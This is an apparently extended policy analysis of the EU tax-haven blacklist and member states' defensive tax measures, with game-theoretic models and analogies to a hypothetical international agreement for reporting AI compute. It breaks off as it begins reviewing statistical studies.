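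On 9 October ministers moved Vietnam to the monitoring list. By then it had carried out reforms and, as The Brussels Times reported, the Forum had agreed to review it again. The next day a spokesperson for Vietnam's foreign ministry welcomed the decision, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam welcomes EU decision to remove it from tax blacklist* (2026).

Panama moved to the monitoring list at the same time, after more than six years on the EU list. It had reformed its foreign income exemption and obtained a new review. Newsroom Panama's *The European Union has Removed Panama from its Tax Blacklist* (2026) quotes an EU statement that the update reflects "a positive trend in compliance". The other eight jurisdictions in the February table stayed on the EU list.

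### Leaving before the new rating

Vietnam left the list without a better rating. The EU had also removed Antigua and Barbuda without one in October 2024, after that government changed its rules and the Forum agreed to a new review. The EU is thus removing countries once their changes look good enough to review, without waiting for the full review.

There are good reasons to lift penalties before the new review is finished. In September 2024 the Forum agreed to review Antigua and Barbuda again, and it published the result 16 months later, in January 2026. The process took 23 months for Seychelles. If penalties continued until the result, a government that had done what the EU asked could face them for another year or two, and its ministers would have less reason to pass reforms quickly.

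The Council's reports from 2025 and 2026 give the results of five new reviews. Four jurisdictions rose to Largely Compliant: Antigua and Barbuda, Belize, Seychelles and Vanuatu. The fifth, the British Virgin Islands, remained Partially Compliant in March 2025. The group did not list it, citing tangible progress and equal treatment, and accepted a promise to obtain another review by February 2027.

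But a government may pass good legislation and then answer requests slowly, or never inspect the companies that must keep records, and the EU will have lifted the penalties before the Forum finds out. The delay can be longer for a Partially Compliant jurisdiction that was never on the list. It has 18 months to request a new review, and if that review takes as long as those of Antigua and Barbuda or Seychelles, about three years pass between the Partially Compliant rating and the new one.

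In tax, such a delay is often tolerable because, under the five-year rule on company records, a tax authority may still be able to get the records once exchange improves. The delay would do more harm under a compute agreement, because the 30,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could pass the reporting threshold five times in the 16 months that Antigua and Barbuda's review took. An agreement that lifted penalties when a host state passed a reporting law would need a quicker check, such as requiring the state's first set of reports before lifting the penalties.

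### From 17 names to eight

| Revision | Names on the list | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 17 | First list |
| February 2024 | 12 | Turks and Caicos Islands among those leaving |
| October 2024 | 11 | Antigua and Barbuda left |
| February 2025 | 11 | Same names |
| October 2025 | 11 | Same names |
| February 2026 | 10 | Fiji, Samoa, and Trinidad and Tobago left; Turks and Caicos Islands and Vietnam joined |
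| October 2026 | 8 | Panama and Vietnam left |

Between 2017 and 2024, the EU added jurisdictions to the list as well as removing them. It added Fiji in 2019, Panama in 2020 and the Turks and Caicos Islands in 2022.

The monitoring list has become shorter too. It had 47 names in December 2017 and nine in February 2026, so the two lists together fell from 64 names to 19. Many governments must therefore have met their commitments or otherwise satisfied the group, rather than just moving from the blacklist to the monitoring list. However, the blacklist's latest fall, from ten names to eight, came entirely from moving jurisdictions to the monitoring list.

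Removal from the list is not always a lasting success. The Turks and Caicos Islands promised in January 2022 to enforce its rules on real economic activity, but it failed to fix the problems and went on the list that October. It came off in February 2024 after taking some measures, although the OECD's reviewers still wanted improvements. In November 2025 the reviewers urged it to do more and to punish companies where appropriate, and in February 2026 it went back on the list.

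The number of names also depends on which places the EU screens and how it reads its criteria. International Tax Review criticized the first list for leaving out known tax havens. In February 2026 the group stopped counting the convention against three US territories, after the US Treasury explained that existing treaties already allowed them to exchange information. All three stayed on the list for other reasons, but a similar explanation could remove another name without any change in the law. A longer list may only mean that the EU has screened more places or tightened a criterion.

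Counting the names on the list gives each jurisdiction equal weight, however much money it attracts. Seven of the eight remaining jurisdictions are small island territories or states, and the eighth is Russia. Removing Samoa and removing Panama each shortened the list by one name, although the two may matter very differently to a tax authority looking for hidden accounts. To measure the list's success, the EU would need to know how much money or business moved and how much of that the list caused. EU officials began discussing the list's expected and measured effects in 2025, and in June 2026 ministers encouraged them to keep evaluating how effective the penalties are.

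## The legal record: what listing costs

EU finance ministers approve the list together, but each member state taxes dealings with listed jurisdictions under its own law. In December 2019 the Council of the European Union endorsed guidance under which every member state should apply at least one of four tax measures from 1 January 2021. The guidance is a political commitment, not EU legislation, and it leaves the design of the measures to national governments. It requires the tax treatment to be harsher than for an unlisted jurisdiction, since listing would otherwise deter nobody. A measure should end when the jurisdiction corrects the problem that led to its listing, or as soon as possible afterward.

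### Four tax measures

A company normally subtracts interest, royalties and fees from its profit before it pays tax. The guidance allows a member state to refuse this deduction when the payment goes to a listed jurisdiction.

Controlled-foreign-company rules make a parent company pay tax on a foreign subsidiary's income, even if the subsidiary keeps the money. Member states already have such rules for subsidiaries anywhere in the world, so a state that chooses this measure has to tighten them for subsidiaries in listed jurisdictions. For instance, it can drop exemptions or tax all of the subsidiary's income instead of only certain kinds.

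With a withholding tax, the company making a payment sends part of it to its own tax authority instead of to the recipient. Many states exempt dividends that a parent company receives from a foreign subsidiary. Under the last measure in the guidance, they can limit or refuse that exemption if the subsidiary is in a listed jurisdiction.

The Council of the EU counted the states using each measure at the end of September 2025.

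| Measure | Member states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing deductions | 17 | Denmark, for all payments to related parties |
| Controlled-foreign-company rules | 17 | Austria, which presumes that a subsidiary in a listed jurisdiction pays little tax |
| Withholding tax | 15 | Slovakia, at 35% on any payment to a company |
| Limits on the dividend exemption | 13 | Malta, which refuses the exemption |

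All 27 EU states applied at least one measure, and 18 applied two or more. Withholding rates ranged from 5% on dividends in Bulgaria to 75% in France. But France applies the 75% rate only where the EU listed the jurisdiction for facilitating offshore structures. Based on the reasons the EU gave in February 2026, the rate would apply to three of the eight jurisdictions now on the list: Anguilla, the Turks and Caicos Islands, and Vanuatu.

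Several governments also exempt a company that shows its dealing was genuine. Italy allows the deduction if the transaction really took place and had a reasonable economic rationale, and Belgium, Greece and Portugal have similar exceptions. These make sense in tax, where the usual worry is a payment made only to move profit. They would greatly weaken a penalty for unreported compute, because a developer who rents chips in an outside host state is paying a real price for a real service.

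### A 10 million euro interest payment

Suppose an EU company earns 10 million euros before interest and pays all of it as interest to an affiliate in a listed jurisdiction with no corporate tax. The company's corporate tax rate is 25%.

| Situation | Corporate tax (million euros) | Withholding tax (million euros) | Total (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loan from the affiliate | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
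| Loan, no measure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loan, deduction refused | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Loan, 25% withholding tax | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Loan, both measures | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Either measure alone only cancels the advantage of the loan. The group pays a penalty, equal to half of the interest, only when both apply. Ten member states have both measures in their law, but not always for the same payment. Denmark's withholding tax, for example, covers only dividends, and Germany does not apply its two measures to the same payment.

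The company and its affiliate belong to one group, so the group bears the whole cost whichever of them formally owes the tax. If the lender were an independent bank, the loan contract might require the borrower to cover any withholding tax. The borrower would then have to pay 13.3 million euros for the bank to receive 10 million.

The listed government loses money only if the affiliate closes or moves, or if new companies stay away. If the affiliate spends 50,000 euros a year on registration fees and local directors, its departure would cost the jurisdiction that amount, while staying could cost the group millions. Companies therefore have a much stronger reason to leave than the government has to keep any one of them, and the government may feel little pressure until many have left. The statistical studies address whether companies do leave.

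In an expert statement to the German parliament, Schanz objected that the planned measures would affect listed jurisdictions only indirectly, through the companies and people doing business there. Schanz argued that most of this business was ordinary operating business and that the bill therefore went well beyond what was appropriate. This is a fair objection to broad measures, but the indirect effect is deliberate. Freyer (2021) writes in *Mit dem Steueroasen-Abwehrgesetz gegen die Steuerflucht* that the act is meant to stop people and companies from starting or continuing business relations with listed jurisdictions.

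### Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg

| | Germany | Netherlands | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | All four | Withholding tax and controlled-foreign-company rules | Refusing deductions |
| Main payments covered | Interest, insurance premiums, service fees and most other business costs | Interest, royalties and dividends | Interest and royalties |
| Recipient | Related or unrelated | Related companies | Related companies |
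| Withholding rate | 15% | 25%, or 25.8% on dividends | None |

Germany's law is the broadest of the three and the slowest to take full effect. Under the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz zur Abwehr von Steuervermeidung und unfairem Steuerwettbewerb* (2021), the act against tax havens, two ministries name the jurisdictions in a regulation. To be named, a jurisdiction must be on the EU list and fail one of the act's own tests, which largely match the EU criteria. If the regulation takes effect during 2026, the withholding tax and the stricter controlled-foreign-company rules start in January 2027, the dividend exemption ends in January 2029, and companies lose their deductions in January 2030.

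The measures stop much faster than they start. Once a jurisdiction passes the tests, they stop applying from 1 January of that year, so a reform in November cancels the penalties for the preceding ten months. That gives a government a reason to finish a reform before the year ends. The long delay before the deduction ban applies gives companies time to rearrange their business, but it also lets a government put off reform for years before it faces the full penalty.

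Germany does not refuse a deduction if it already taxes the corresponding income. In the example, it would collect 1.5 million euros in withholding tax and allow the deduction. At a 25% corporate tax rate, the loan would still save the group a net 1 million euros, unless another German rule prevented this.

The act also requires a German company to describe its business with the listed jurisdiction, supply the contracts and, with an exception for companies traded on certain stock exchanges, name the people who own the company it deals with there. The German company must also swear that its records are complete if the tax office asks. Germany can thus get from a domestic company some of the information that the listed government will not provide. Members of a compute agreement could likewise require their own developers to report the compute they rent abroad, although this would miss customers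 based outside the member states.

The Dutch tax on interest and royalties took effect in January 2021 under a December 2019 law, which EY summarizes in *Netherlands introduces new withholding tax on interest & royalty payments*. The government does not expect to earn much from the tax, and Bloomberg Tax notes that it is not meant to raise revenue, so it succeeds if companies stop making the payments. It applies only when the payer and the recipient are under common control, which generally means more than 50% of the voting rights, according to Orbitax's *The Netherlands*. Payments to individuals are exempt. The explanatory memorandum in *Invoering van een bronbelasting op renten en royalty's (Wet bronbelasting 2021)*, from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, says there is no exception for a recipient with a real business. The tax began to cover dividends in 2024, after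 the government found that some companies could still pay them to low-tax jurisdictions without any Dutch tax.

The bill, as published in the Dutch official gazette Officiële bekendmakingen, covers jurisdictions that taxed company profits at less than 9%, or not at all, on 1 October of the previous year, as well as those on an EU list in force during the previous calendar year. Leaving the EU list therefore makes no difference to this tax for a place with no corporate tax, such as Anguilla, so the tax gives its government no reason to reform. Panama and Vietnam tax profits at more than 9%, so they can escape the tax by getting off the list.

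Luxembourg has chosen only one of the four measures. Since 2021 it has barred companies, in certain cases, from deducting interest and royalties owed to related companies in listed jurisdictions, as Elvinger Hoss' *Guidance on defensive tax measures against the EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions* (2022) explains. In the example, the deduction ban would cost the company the full corporate tax on 10 million euros. The ban would not affect dividends, service fees, or interest paid to an independent bank.

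During Vietnam's eight months on the EU list, a company dealing with the country lost nothing under German law, because the earliest measures could not have started before January 2027 and Vietnam left the list in October 2026. The Dutch tax for 2026 depended on the list in force in 2025, when Vietnam was not on it. The bill's wording would let the Dutch government include Vietnam for 2027, even though Vietnam had already left the list. Romania refuses deductions from the date of listing, so a Romanian company could have lost some deductions immediately. If tax penalties pushed Vietnam to reform, they did so mostly through the threat of later losses.

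Of these three laws, only Germany's would plausibly affect the rent in the earlier example of a developer using 30,000 chips abroad. Cloud rent is not interest or a dividend, and it is usually not a royalty. The cloud company is also probably unrelated to the developer. Germany's withholding tax covers services but not payments for using someone else's property, so the result might depend on whether the contract was for a computing service or for the hire of machines. If it was for hire, the developer would face no German penalty until the deduction ban began, three years after the withholding tax did.

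### Audits, disclosure and EU funds

Listing also brings more scrutiny and paperwork. By September 2025, 20 member states gave extra audit attention to taxpayers who dealt with listed jurisdictions, and 18 monitored certain transactions more closely. Belgium requires companies to report payments to listed jurisdictions if the payments exceed 100,000 euros a year. Sweden also applies its extra checks to jurisdictions on the monitoring list, so a government cannot avoid them there by promising reforms.

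KPMG's *Maßnahmen gegen Steueroasen* (2024) describes two further effects of listing. Under DAC 6, an EU directive, tax advisers and sometimes their clients must disclose certain cross-border arrangements to the tax authorities, and a deductible payment to a related company in a listed jurisdiction can trigger this duty. Large multinationals must also publish country-by-country reports, which are separate from the confidential reports that tax authorities exchange under criterion 3.2. These public reports must show figures for each listed jurisdiction separately, while most other non-EU countries may be combined into one total. A company may want to avoid the questions that a separate entry could raise. Germany also took listing into account when giving companies financial help during the COVID-19 pandemic.

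The direct consequences for the listed jurisdiction are smaller. Simmons & Simmons report that it cannot receive financing from the European Fund for Sustainable Development, which supports investment in poorer countries. Losing access could matter to Vanuatu, but a rich state that hosts data centers would probably never have applied.

Disclosure only helps if officials use it. The European Court of Auditors (2024) visited five member states and found that they made few checks on the DAC 6 reports they received and had fined no one for failing to report. According to the auditors, tax administrations used just 16% of the reports for further proceedings (Euronews, 2024). The reporting form does not require the filer to name the non-EU countries involved, so officials have trouble picking out the reports that concern a listed jurisdiction. The auditors want the country field to become mandatory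 by the end of 2027. A system for reporting compute would need mandatory fields for the host state and the customer from the start.

### Uneven application

The auditors also found that penalties varied among member states. Only seven of the 27 applied all four tax measures in January 2023. The auditors warned that this flexibility might weaken the deterrent, because a company could base its dealings with listed jurisdictions in a member state with fewer measures. In the interest example, a group that faced a penalty in Portugal might arrange the loan through Poland, which applies only controlled-foreign-company rules.

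According to Casano (2026), in *Anatomy of the EU tax list*, the European Commission judged earlier national measures unsuccessful because multinationals redirected their transactions through member states with weaker rules. The EU adopted a common list partly to solve this problem. The list identifies which jurisdictions governments should penalize, but each government chooses its own penalty. The jurisdictions penalized also vary somewhat, because Spain, Portugal and Lithuania apply their measures to national lists. In September 2025, Spain's list covered almost all of the jurisdictions on the EU list.

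The auditors described a risk but did not report how many companies had actually rerouted payments. Any figure would have been uncertain, because the EU has no common way to assess whether its measures against tax avoidance work. Of the five states the auditors visited, only the Netherlands had its own method. According to a Dutch government report that the auditors cite, payments from the Netherlands to low-tax countries fell by almost 85%, from 38 billion euros in 2019 to 6 billion in 2022.

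The new withholding tax probably explains a good part of the drop, because it began midway through the period. But the Dutch report attributes the drop to several measures, and the figure covers low-tax countries in general, including many that the EU has never listed. Some of the money may also have reached the same places through another country. So although the figure is good evidence that companies respond when a tax removes their gain, it is weak evidence about the effect of listing.

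Progress since the audit has been slow. The European Commission's *EU updates list of non-cooperative tax jurisdictions* (October 2025) mentions continuing efforts to improve coordination. Member states completed their first annual monitoring of the measures in 2025, and ministers welcomed the results that December. The working group's June 2026 report records no agreement on a common penalty.

According to the Council's table, six states applied all four measures in September 2025, one fewer than the auditors had counted for January 2023. The detailed findings are still not public. The register entry for the Austrian Parliament's *Report on the annual monitoring of the implementation of tax defensive measures* (2025) marks the document as restricted.

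### Limits from treaties and EU law

Tax treaties limit what a government can charge. They usually set maximum withholding rates, and they normally stay in force when the EU lists one of the parties. Croatia does not apply its 20% withholding tax if a treaty is in force. Sweden falls back on its general controlled-foreign-company rules. When the Dutch government proposed its tax on dividends, it acknowledged in Officiële bekendmakingen that its treaties with some low-tax or listed jurisdictions would let it charge only 5% or nothing, and it promised to seek changes to them. According to EY, the original Dutch tax on interest and royalties gave treaty partners a three-year grace period.

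Germany was blunter and wrote into its act that tax treaties do not limit the measures. The penalty is therefore effective within Germany, but a treaty partner could complain that Germany had broken the treaty. Cyprus chose a middle course in 2025. It may seek to renegotiate a treaty if the partner stays on the EU list for three years in a row.

EU law sets another limit because it protects the free movement of capital, even between a member state and a country outside the EU. In *X GmbH* (case C-135/17), decided in 2019, the EU's Court of Justice considered German controlled-foreign-company rules applied to a stake in a Swiss company. The court accepted that a state may restrict capital movements to prevent artificial arrangements, but said the taxpayer must normally have a chance to show a commercial reason. The state need not offer that chance if it has no legal means of getting information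 from the other country to check that reason. A state can therefore justify harsh rules more easily when they target a jurisdiction that withholds information than when they target one that shares it but has a tax regime the EU dislikes.

EU law restricts a measure less if it applies only between companies under common control. The court generally judges such measures under the freedom to set up a business in another member state, which does not extend to countries outside the EU. The Dutch tax has no exception for real businesses, but it may be easier to defend because it applies only to related companies.

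### Panama against Argentina

A country that blacklists others also risks a challenge under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, such as the one Panama brought against Argentina in case DS453. Argentina classed countries as cooperative if they exchanged tax information with it or had begun negotiating to do so, and it applied eight measures to the rest. These included a heavier tax on interest payments, delayed deductions, and restrictions on reinsurance and on access to its capital market. Panama argued that this violated the General Agreement on Trade in Services, which requires a WTO member to treat "like" services and suppliers from all other members equally well.

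A WTO panel agreed with Panama in September 2015. It presumed that the services were alike because Argentina's rules depended on where the supplier came from. Where Argentina invoked the exception for measures that a government needs to enforce its own laws, the panel rejected the defense, largely because Argentina was inconsistent. Argentina had counted some countries as cooperative merely for opening negotiations, although they sent it no information.

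In April 2016 the WTO's Appellate Body reversed the finding that the services were alike. It held that a panel may presume likeness only if a measure distinguishes between suppliers solely by origin. Argentina's distinction also reflected whether it could obtain tax information, so the panel should have examined how the suppliers competed, including whether access to that information affected competition. Without a finding of likeness there was no finding of discrimination, and Argentina did not have to change its measures.

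Argentina won because of an error in the panel's reasoning, so the case does not establish that blacklist penalties are lawful. The Appellate Body also held that the policy reasons for a measure should be considered under the exceptions, not when deciding whether the measure treats a supplier less favorably. If customers see two suppliers as interchangeable, a government that penalizes one of them may still have to rely on an exception, and then consistency matters again. The EU would have to explain why it removed Vietnam before the Global Forum had confirmed that information exchange had improved. Members of a compute agreement that penalized cloud services from host states outside the agreement would face the same questions, because customers may well regard an hour on the same chip as the same service whether or not the host government reports it.

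## Theory: when a listed state should give way

Vietnam's government sought a new review before EU penalties had cost companies much, so it may have been reacting to expected future penalties. But a listed state can also lose customers, loans and reputation even if no tax official acts, and some researchers think these losses matter more than the penalties.

### Reputation, penalties and banks

Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, summarize political scientist Jason Sharman's 2009 account. In this account, a blacklist marks a jurisdiction as a bad actor, and influential domestic groups that fear losing money press their government to reform. A financial center that serves well-known institutions may expect them to leave if it is named, so its government has a reason to give in before the list appears. If fear alone brings reform, no money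 leaves, which makes the account hard to test with financial data.

Direct penalties work more simply than naming and shaming. Companies move their business out of the listed state to avoid the extra tax, and its government reforms to win the business back. *The EU and the Politics of Blacklisting Tax Havens* (Arel-Bundock, Crasnic and colleagues, 2023) treats this economic threat as a separate mechanism, and cites research on sanctions in general which finds that most fail. Targets can turn to unofficial channels or to third states that ignore the sanctions, and elites often avoid the economic losses more easily than everyone else.

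Banks and investors may also act on a list without any government telling them to. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, examines this at the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and lists states that fall short. Morse argues that the organization must be a credible judge of states' policies and that the states must be competing for capital. Banks then learn about risk from a listing and may restrict lending or refuse to let a listed state's banks expand abroad.

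The FATF is a useful case because it calls for so few penalties. By late 2020, according to Case-Ruchala and Nance, it had called for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea. Other listed states that reformed must have had another reason. Banks were, however, supposed to examine those states' transactions more closely, which also raises costs.

| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
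|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Governments reform before listing or soon after it, even without penalties, especially where customers value respectability | Respectable centers stay listed for years without reforming or losing customers |
| Direct penalties | Payments that members tax fall while other payments do not, and the states that depend on them reform first | States reform just as quickly where members impose no penalties |
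| Banks and investors | Capital leaves even from countries that impose no penalties, mostly from states that need foreign money | Capital flows do not change after a trusted body lists a state |

Reputation and market pressure are easy to confuse, since both involve customers leaving by choice. The timing of banks' reactions can help distinguish them, because a list can inform banks only of something they did not already know. Vietnam's poor rating was public three months before the EU listed it, so banks that cared about the information should have reacted mostly when the rating came out. A later reaction to the listing itself would point to stigma or penalties. An early reaction would be harder to interpret, because an attentive bank could have expected the listing.

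Shaming also needs an audience that accepts the accuser's right to judge. Sullivan's review of Sharman's earlier book *Havens in a Storm* describes how 35 tax havens beat back the OECD's campaign between 1998 and 2002, largely by arguing against it with the support of like-minded third parties. The EU list is open to similar attacks. Arel-Bundock and colleagues report the complaint that it leaves out the EU's own tax havens, such as Luxembourg, Ireland and the Netherlands. Penalties may partly make up for this weakness. IFC Review's *The Big Debate* suggests that a list people consider illegitimate can still work, as long as listed states face the threat of painful sanctions.

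### A simple decision test

Suppose a government gains *B* million euros a year by staying outside a standard. If the EU lists it, defensive measures will cost it *D* million a year, and damage to its reputation will cost it another *S* million, including any business that banks and investors withdraw on their own initiative. The chance of listing is *p*. A government that cares only about the money should comply when

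*p*(*D* + *S*) > *B*.

Suppose *B* = 40, *D* = 25 and *S* = 30, in millions. If listing is certain, the government expects to lose 55 million, which is more than 40 million, so it complies. If the chance of listing is 0.6, it expects to lose 33 million and does not comply. It complies only if the chance is above about 0.73.

With these numbers, neither penalties nor reputational damage alone would make the government comply, even if listing were certain. So a study that found only a modest loss from penalties would not prove them useless, because that loss, added to the reputational damage, might have been enough to change the government's decision. The EU could also make this government comply without harsher penalties, by making its rules predictable enough to raise the chance of listing from 0.6 to 0.8.

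The same test should apply after listing, with *p* equal to 1, but only if reform recovers everything the government has lost. Penalties end when members lift them, but customers who left may not return. If reform would bring back only 10 million of the 30 million lost through reputation, the government would recover 35 million in total, less than the 40 million it would lose by reforming, so it stays on the list. It would have reformed in response to a credible warning, before those customers left. This may be one reason to send letters and set deadlines before listing, as the EU does.

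The monitoring list lets a government promise reform, an option the test leaves out. A government that does so keeps earning its 40 million until the deadline, and for longer if the EU grants an extension, so a promise is weak evidence that it has decided to give up the business.

*S* might even be negative. The EU Tax Observatory, a research institute, summarizes a study of the FATF's lists that raises the possibility of a "stigma paradox", in which listing attracts investors looking for lax rules. If listing brought in 10 million of new business, the penalties of 25 million would leave a net loss of only 15 million. Statistical studies disagree about how much money moves after a listing, and in which direction.

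### The last haven

A haven gains more from staying outside when fewer others do. Suppose customers spend 200 million a year on secrecy, split equally among five havens, so each earns 40 million. If three join, the remaining two earn 100 million each.

| Havens remaining | Yearly gain for each (million euros) | Would an expected loss of 55 million be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | Yes |
| 4 | 50 | Yes |
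| 3 | 67 | No |
| 2 | 100 | No |
| 1 | 200 | No |

A campaign that threatens each haven with the same loss would close two of them and then stall, because customers would still spend 200 million, now in the remaining three. Havens that foresee this have a reason to hold out from the start, since each would rather be one of those three.

*Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2010) models one high-tax government and two havens. Some investors never move their money abroad. Others would use only one particular haven, perhaps because of its language or location. The rest choose the haven with the lower fee. Each haven can charge at most the tax its customers save.

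Suppose each haven's loyal customers would otherwise owe 20 million in tax, and customers who shop around would owe 60 million. With both havens open, competition for the shoppers drives fees down, and each haven can expect to earn 20 million. If one closes, its loyal customers keep their money at home and pay tax. Without a rival, the other haven can charge its own customers and all the shoppers fees equal to their full tax saving, and it earns 80 million, four times as much as before.

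In the model, the government pays havens to close. If it approaches them one after the other, it must pay the first 20 million and the second 80 million. The total of 100 million equals the tax it would recover, so it gains nothing. It does better with a joint offer that takes effect only if both havens accept. Neither can then hope to become the last haven, so each accepts the 20 million it earns under competition, and the government pays 40 million. If no customers are loyal, competition already reduces both havens' earnings to zero, so a joint offer would cost nothing.

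Elsayyad and Konrad conclude that governments should tackle all the havens together or, if they have to go one at a time, start with the strongest. For example, if one haven's loyal customers were worth 30 million and the other's 10 million, closing the stronger one first would cost 100 million in total, while closing the weaker one first would cost about 113 million. Elsayyad and Konrad note that the OECD's information agreements at the time were mostly with smaller havens.

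They also find that closing only one haven can leave the high-tax country worse off than doing nothing. In the first example, the government would pay 20 million to recover 20 million in tax, but the remaining haven would raise its fees, and the country and its investors would lose 60 million a year to it. Losses could therefore grow even as the blacklist gets shorter, depending on how much the remaining havens can raise their fees.

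Blacklists threaten penalties, whereas Elsayyad and Konrad model payments. They chose payments mainly for simplicity and acknowledge that the costs of penalties may differ. Their cost figures don't transfer directly to blacklists, because a government has to pay a haven that accepts its offer but doesn't have to penalize one that gives in to a threat. Their finding that the remaining havens gain more as others quit does apply to blacklists. Members can counter that gain with harsher penalties only up to a point, because once their companies have stopped dealing with a haven, there are no dealings left to tax.

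Setting one deadline for every haven is not enough either. When the five havens in the table decide separately, one that expects the other four to comply also expects to earn 200 million as the only haven left, and it will accept a loss of 55 million for that. A conditional pledge removes this incentive. Suppose each haven promises to reform only if all the others do, and members penalize any haven that refuses to promise. A haven that refused would end the deal and continue to share the market with four rivals, so it would lose 55 million to keep 40 million. The EU does not make its requests conditional in this way, even when it sends them to several jurisdictions at once.

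The effect is probably weaker in practice than in the model, because places that are not blacklisted also sell secrecy or low tax. Arel-Bundock and colleagues cite an estimate that European countries, including the United Kingdom and Switzerland, are responsible for nearly 44% of global tax losses. If customers can move to large centers that the EU does not list, the last listed haven cannot raise its fees very far. Its government then has less reason to resist, but closing the haven also achieves less.

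### Climate clubs

Climate policy has a similar problem with states that stay outside agreements. Each country pays for its own emission cuts, while most of the benefit goes to others. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposes a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He tests 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model of the world economy with 15 regions, and finds that no region joins without a tariff.

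In one example, the minimum price is 25 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide, the other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| Tariff on non-members | Net result if the US joins | Net result if it stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

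Without a tariff, the United States does better outside because it benefits from other countries' cuts while spending almost nothing. If there were a tariff, it would lose 15.6 billion in trade by staying out and gain 36.7 billion by joining and taxing imports from the remaining outsiders. Even without that gain, it would be 7.4 billion better off inside, so the penalty for staying out would be narrowly enough to make joining worthwhile.

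A state joins when its trade would be better inside the club than outside by more than the net cost of the club's obligations. In the example, the trade difference is 52.3 billion and the net cost is 8.2 billion. The club grows if its current members trade enough with at least one outsider to meet this condition, and the new member's tariff then adds to the pressure on the remaining outsiders.

A small club may never put enough pressure on a listed state to make it join. Suppose the club's obligations would cost the state 40 million a year and each member's tariff costs it 6 million a year. If we ignore what the state could earn from its own tariffs, it would stay out while six members' tariffs cost it 36 million, and give way when a seventh member raised the total to 42 million. Tax havens face the opposite pattern, because each one that reforms makes it more profitable for the others to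 remain havens.

States are harder to recruit into a club when its obligations are more demanding. In Nordhaus's model, tariffs of 2% or more bring in every region at the two lowest carbon prices, 12.5 and 25 dollars. At 50 dollars, the club needs a tariff of about 5% to achieve most of the possible gains, and at 100 dollars even a 10% tariff does not bring in every region. Higher carbon prices raise the cost of joining but do not change the tariff's effect on trade. An agreement that asked host states only to report compute would be easier to enforce than one that also capped it.

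The EU's tax penalties apply only to particular payments, so they are narrower than a uniform tariff and resemble the carbon duties that Nordhaus rejects, which tax an import according to the emissions from making it. He argues that such duties would persuade few countries to join because they miss most of what a country emits. The United States exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates. A uniform tariff would affect more of a country's exports, but it would conflict with existing trade law. Nordhaus would amend that law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation.

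### When the assumptions fail

The analysis so far assumes that a single decision-maker weighs the whole country's gains and losses. Nordhaus makes the same assumption and sets aside partisan, ideological and short-sighted behavior. Suppose instead that the 40 million from secrecy goes to law firms close to the ministers, while the 55 million loss falls on exporters and bank customers. The government may then stay outside even though the country loses 15 million a year. Listing can shift this balance by giving the losers a reason to organize, as Sharman expects. Public opinion may help less. Arel-Bundock and colleagues ran a survey experiment in Switzerland in which shaming and economic threats increased support for tax reform only modestly, and they warn that criticism can also provoke anger and defiance.

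Governments also have to guess the numbers. A finance minister who believes that banks will leave may reform even if no bank planned to. Giving way shows that a government expected a loss, but not that the loss would have occurred. Such a belief could last for some time. Case-Ruchala and Nance suggest that people who credit the FATF's lists with moving money may not have updated their view of how the lists work. But if several states stay listed and suffer little, other governments should lower their estimates of *S*, and the threat may stop working.

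Nordhaus's results depend heavily on other countries not retaliating. He calculates that at a 2% tariff the United States would gain 23 billion dollars a year as the club's only member. It would be unlikely to gain that much if every other country imposed a tariff in return. A small island cannot do much damage to the EU, but a large state can, and members that expect retaliation may leave such a state off the list. Weaker states can retaliate together. Arel-Bundock and colleagues point out that a list groups its targets, which can lead them to form alliances against it.

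Finally, the members have to carry out their threats. Nordhaus favors tariffs partly because they can benefit the country that imposes them, whereas many sanctions hurt both sides. Tax penalties benefit that country less, and companies can avoid them. Johannesen (2008), in *Why the fiscal barriers protecting us from tax havens are missing*, tries to explain why most OECD countries had no special tax barriers against havens. In his model, capital moves freely between countries, so a multinational can get around one country's barrier. This makes the barrier less effective, and governments set it lower than would be best for them collectively.

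Some members may not mind if the penalties are weak. Arel-Bundock and colleagues, who interviewed officials and campaigners, argue that the EU designed its list less to force havens to comply than to shape the debate on corporate tax and strengthen the European Commission's position. One EU official, though, described the more practical aim of making "the outside less sweet" for business.

If the chance that members apply their penalties after listing is *q*, the expected loss is *p*(*qD* + *S*). With the earlier numbers and certain listing, the government stays outside once *q* falls to 0.4, because its expected losses of 10 million from penalties and 30 million from reputation then only equal the 40 million it gains. The lower its estimate of the reputational loss, the more reliably members have to apply the penalties. If it expected to lose only 15 million from reputation, even certain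 penalties would only raise its total loss to 40 million, and it would have no financial reason to reform.

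## Statistical studies: what changed after listing

Whether a listed government is better off complying depends on what it stands to lose, and researchers have been trying to measure that since at least 2009. They have studied whether governments change their rules, whether companies with ties to listed places lose value, and whether money moves. Any of these effects can occur without the others. For example, a company's share price can fall even if nobody closes an account. *Effective Tax Blacklists* (Laffitte and Montagner, 2025) reviews the research and concludes that the economic impact of blacklisting seems real but is often modest.

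### Rules: just inside and just outside the cutoff

The EU lists jurisdictions because their rules are weak, so simply comparing listed and unlisted jurisdictions would confuse the effect of the list with the effect of weak rules. Collin (2020), in *Does the threat of being blacklisted change behavior?*, avoided this problem by using the EU's method of choosing which jurisdictions to screen.

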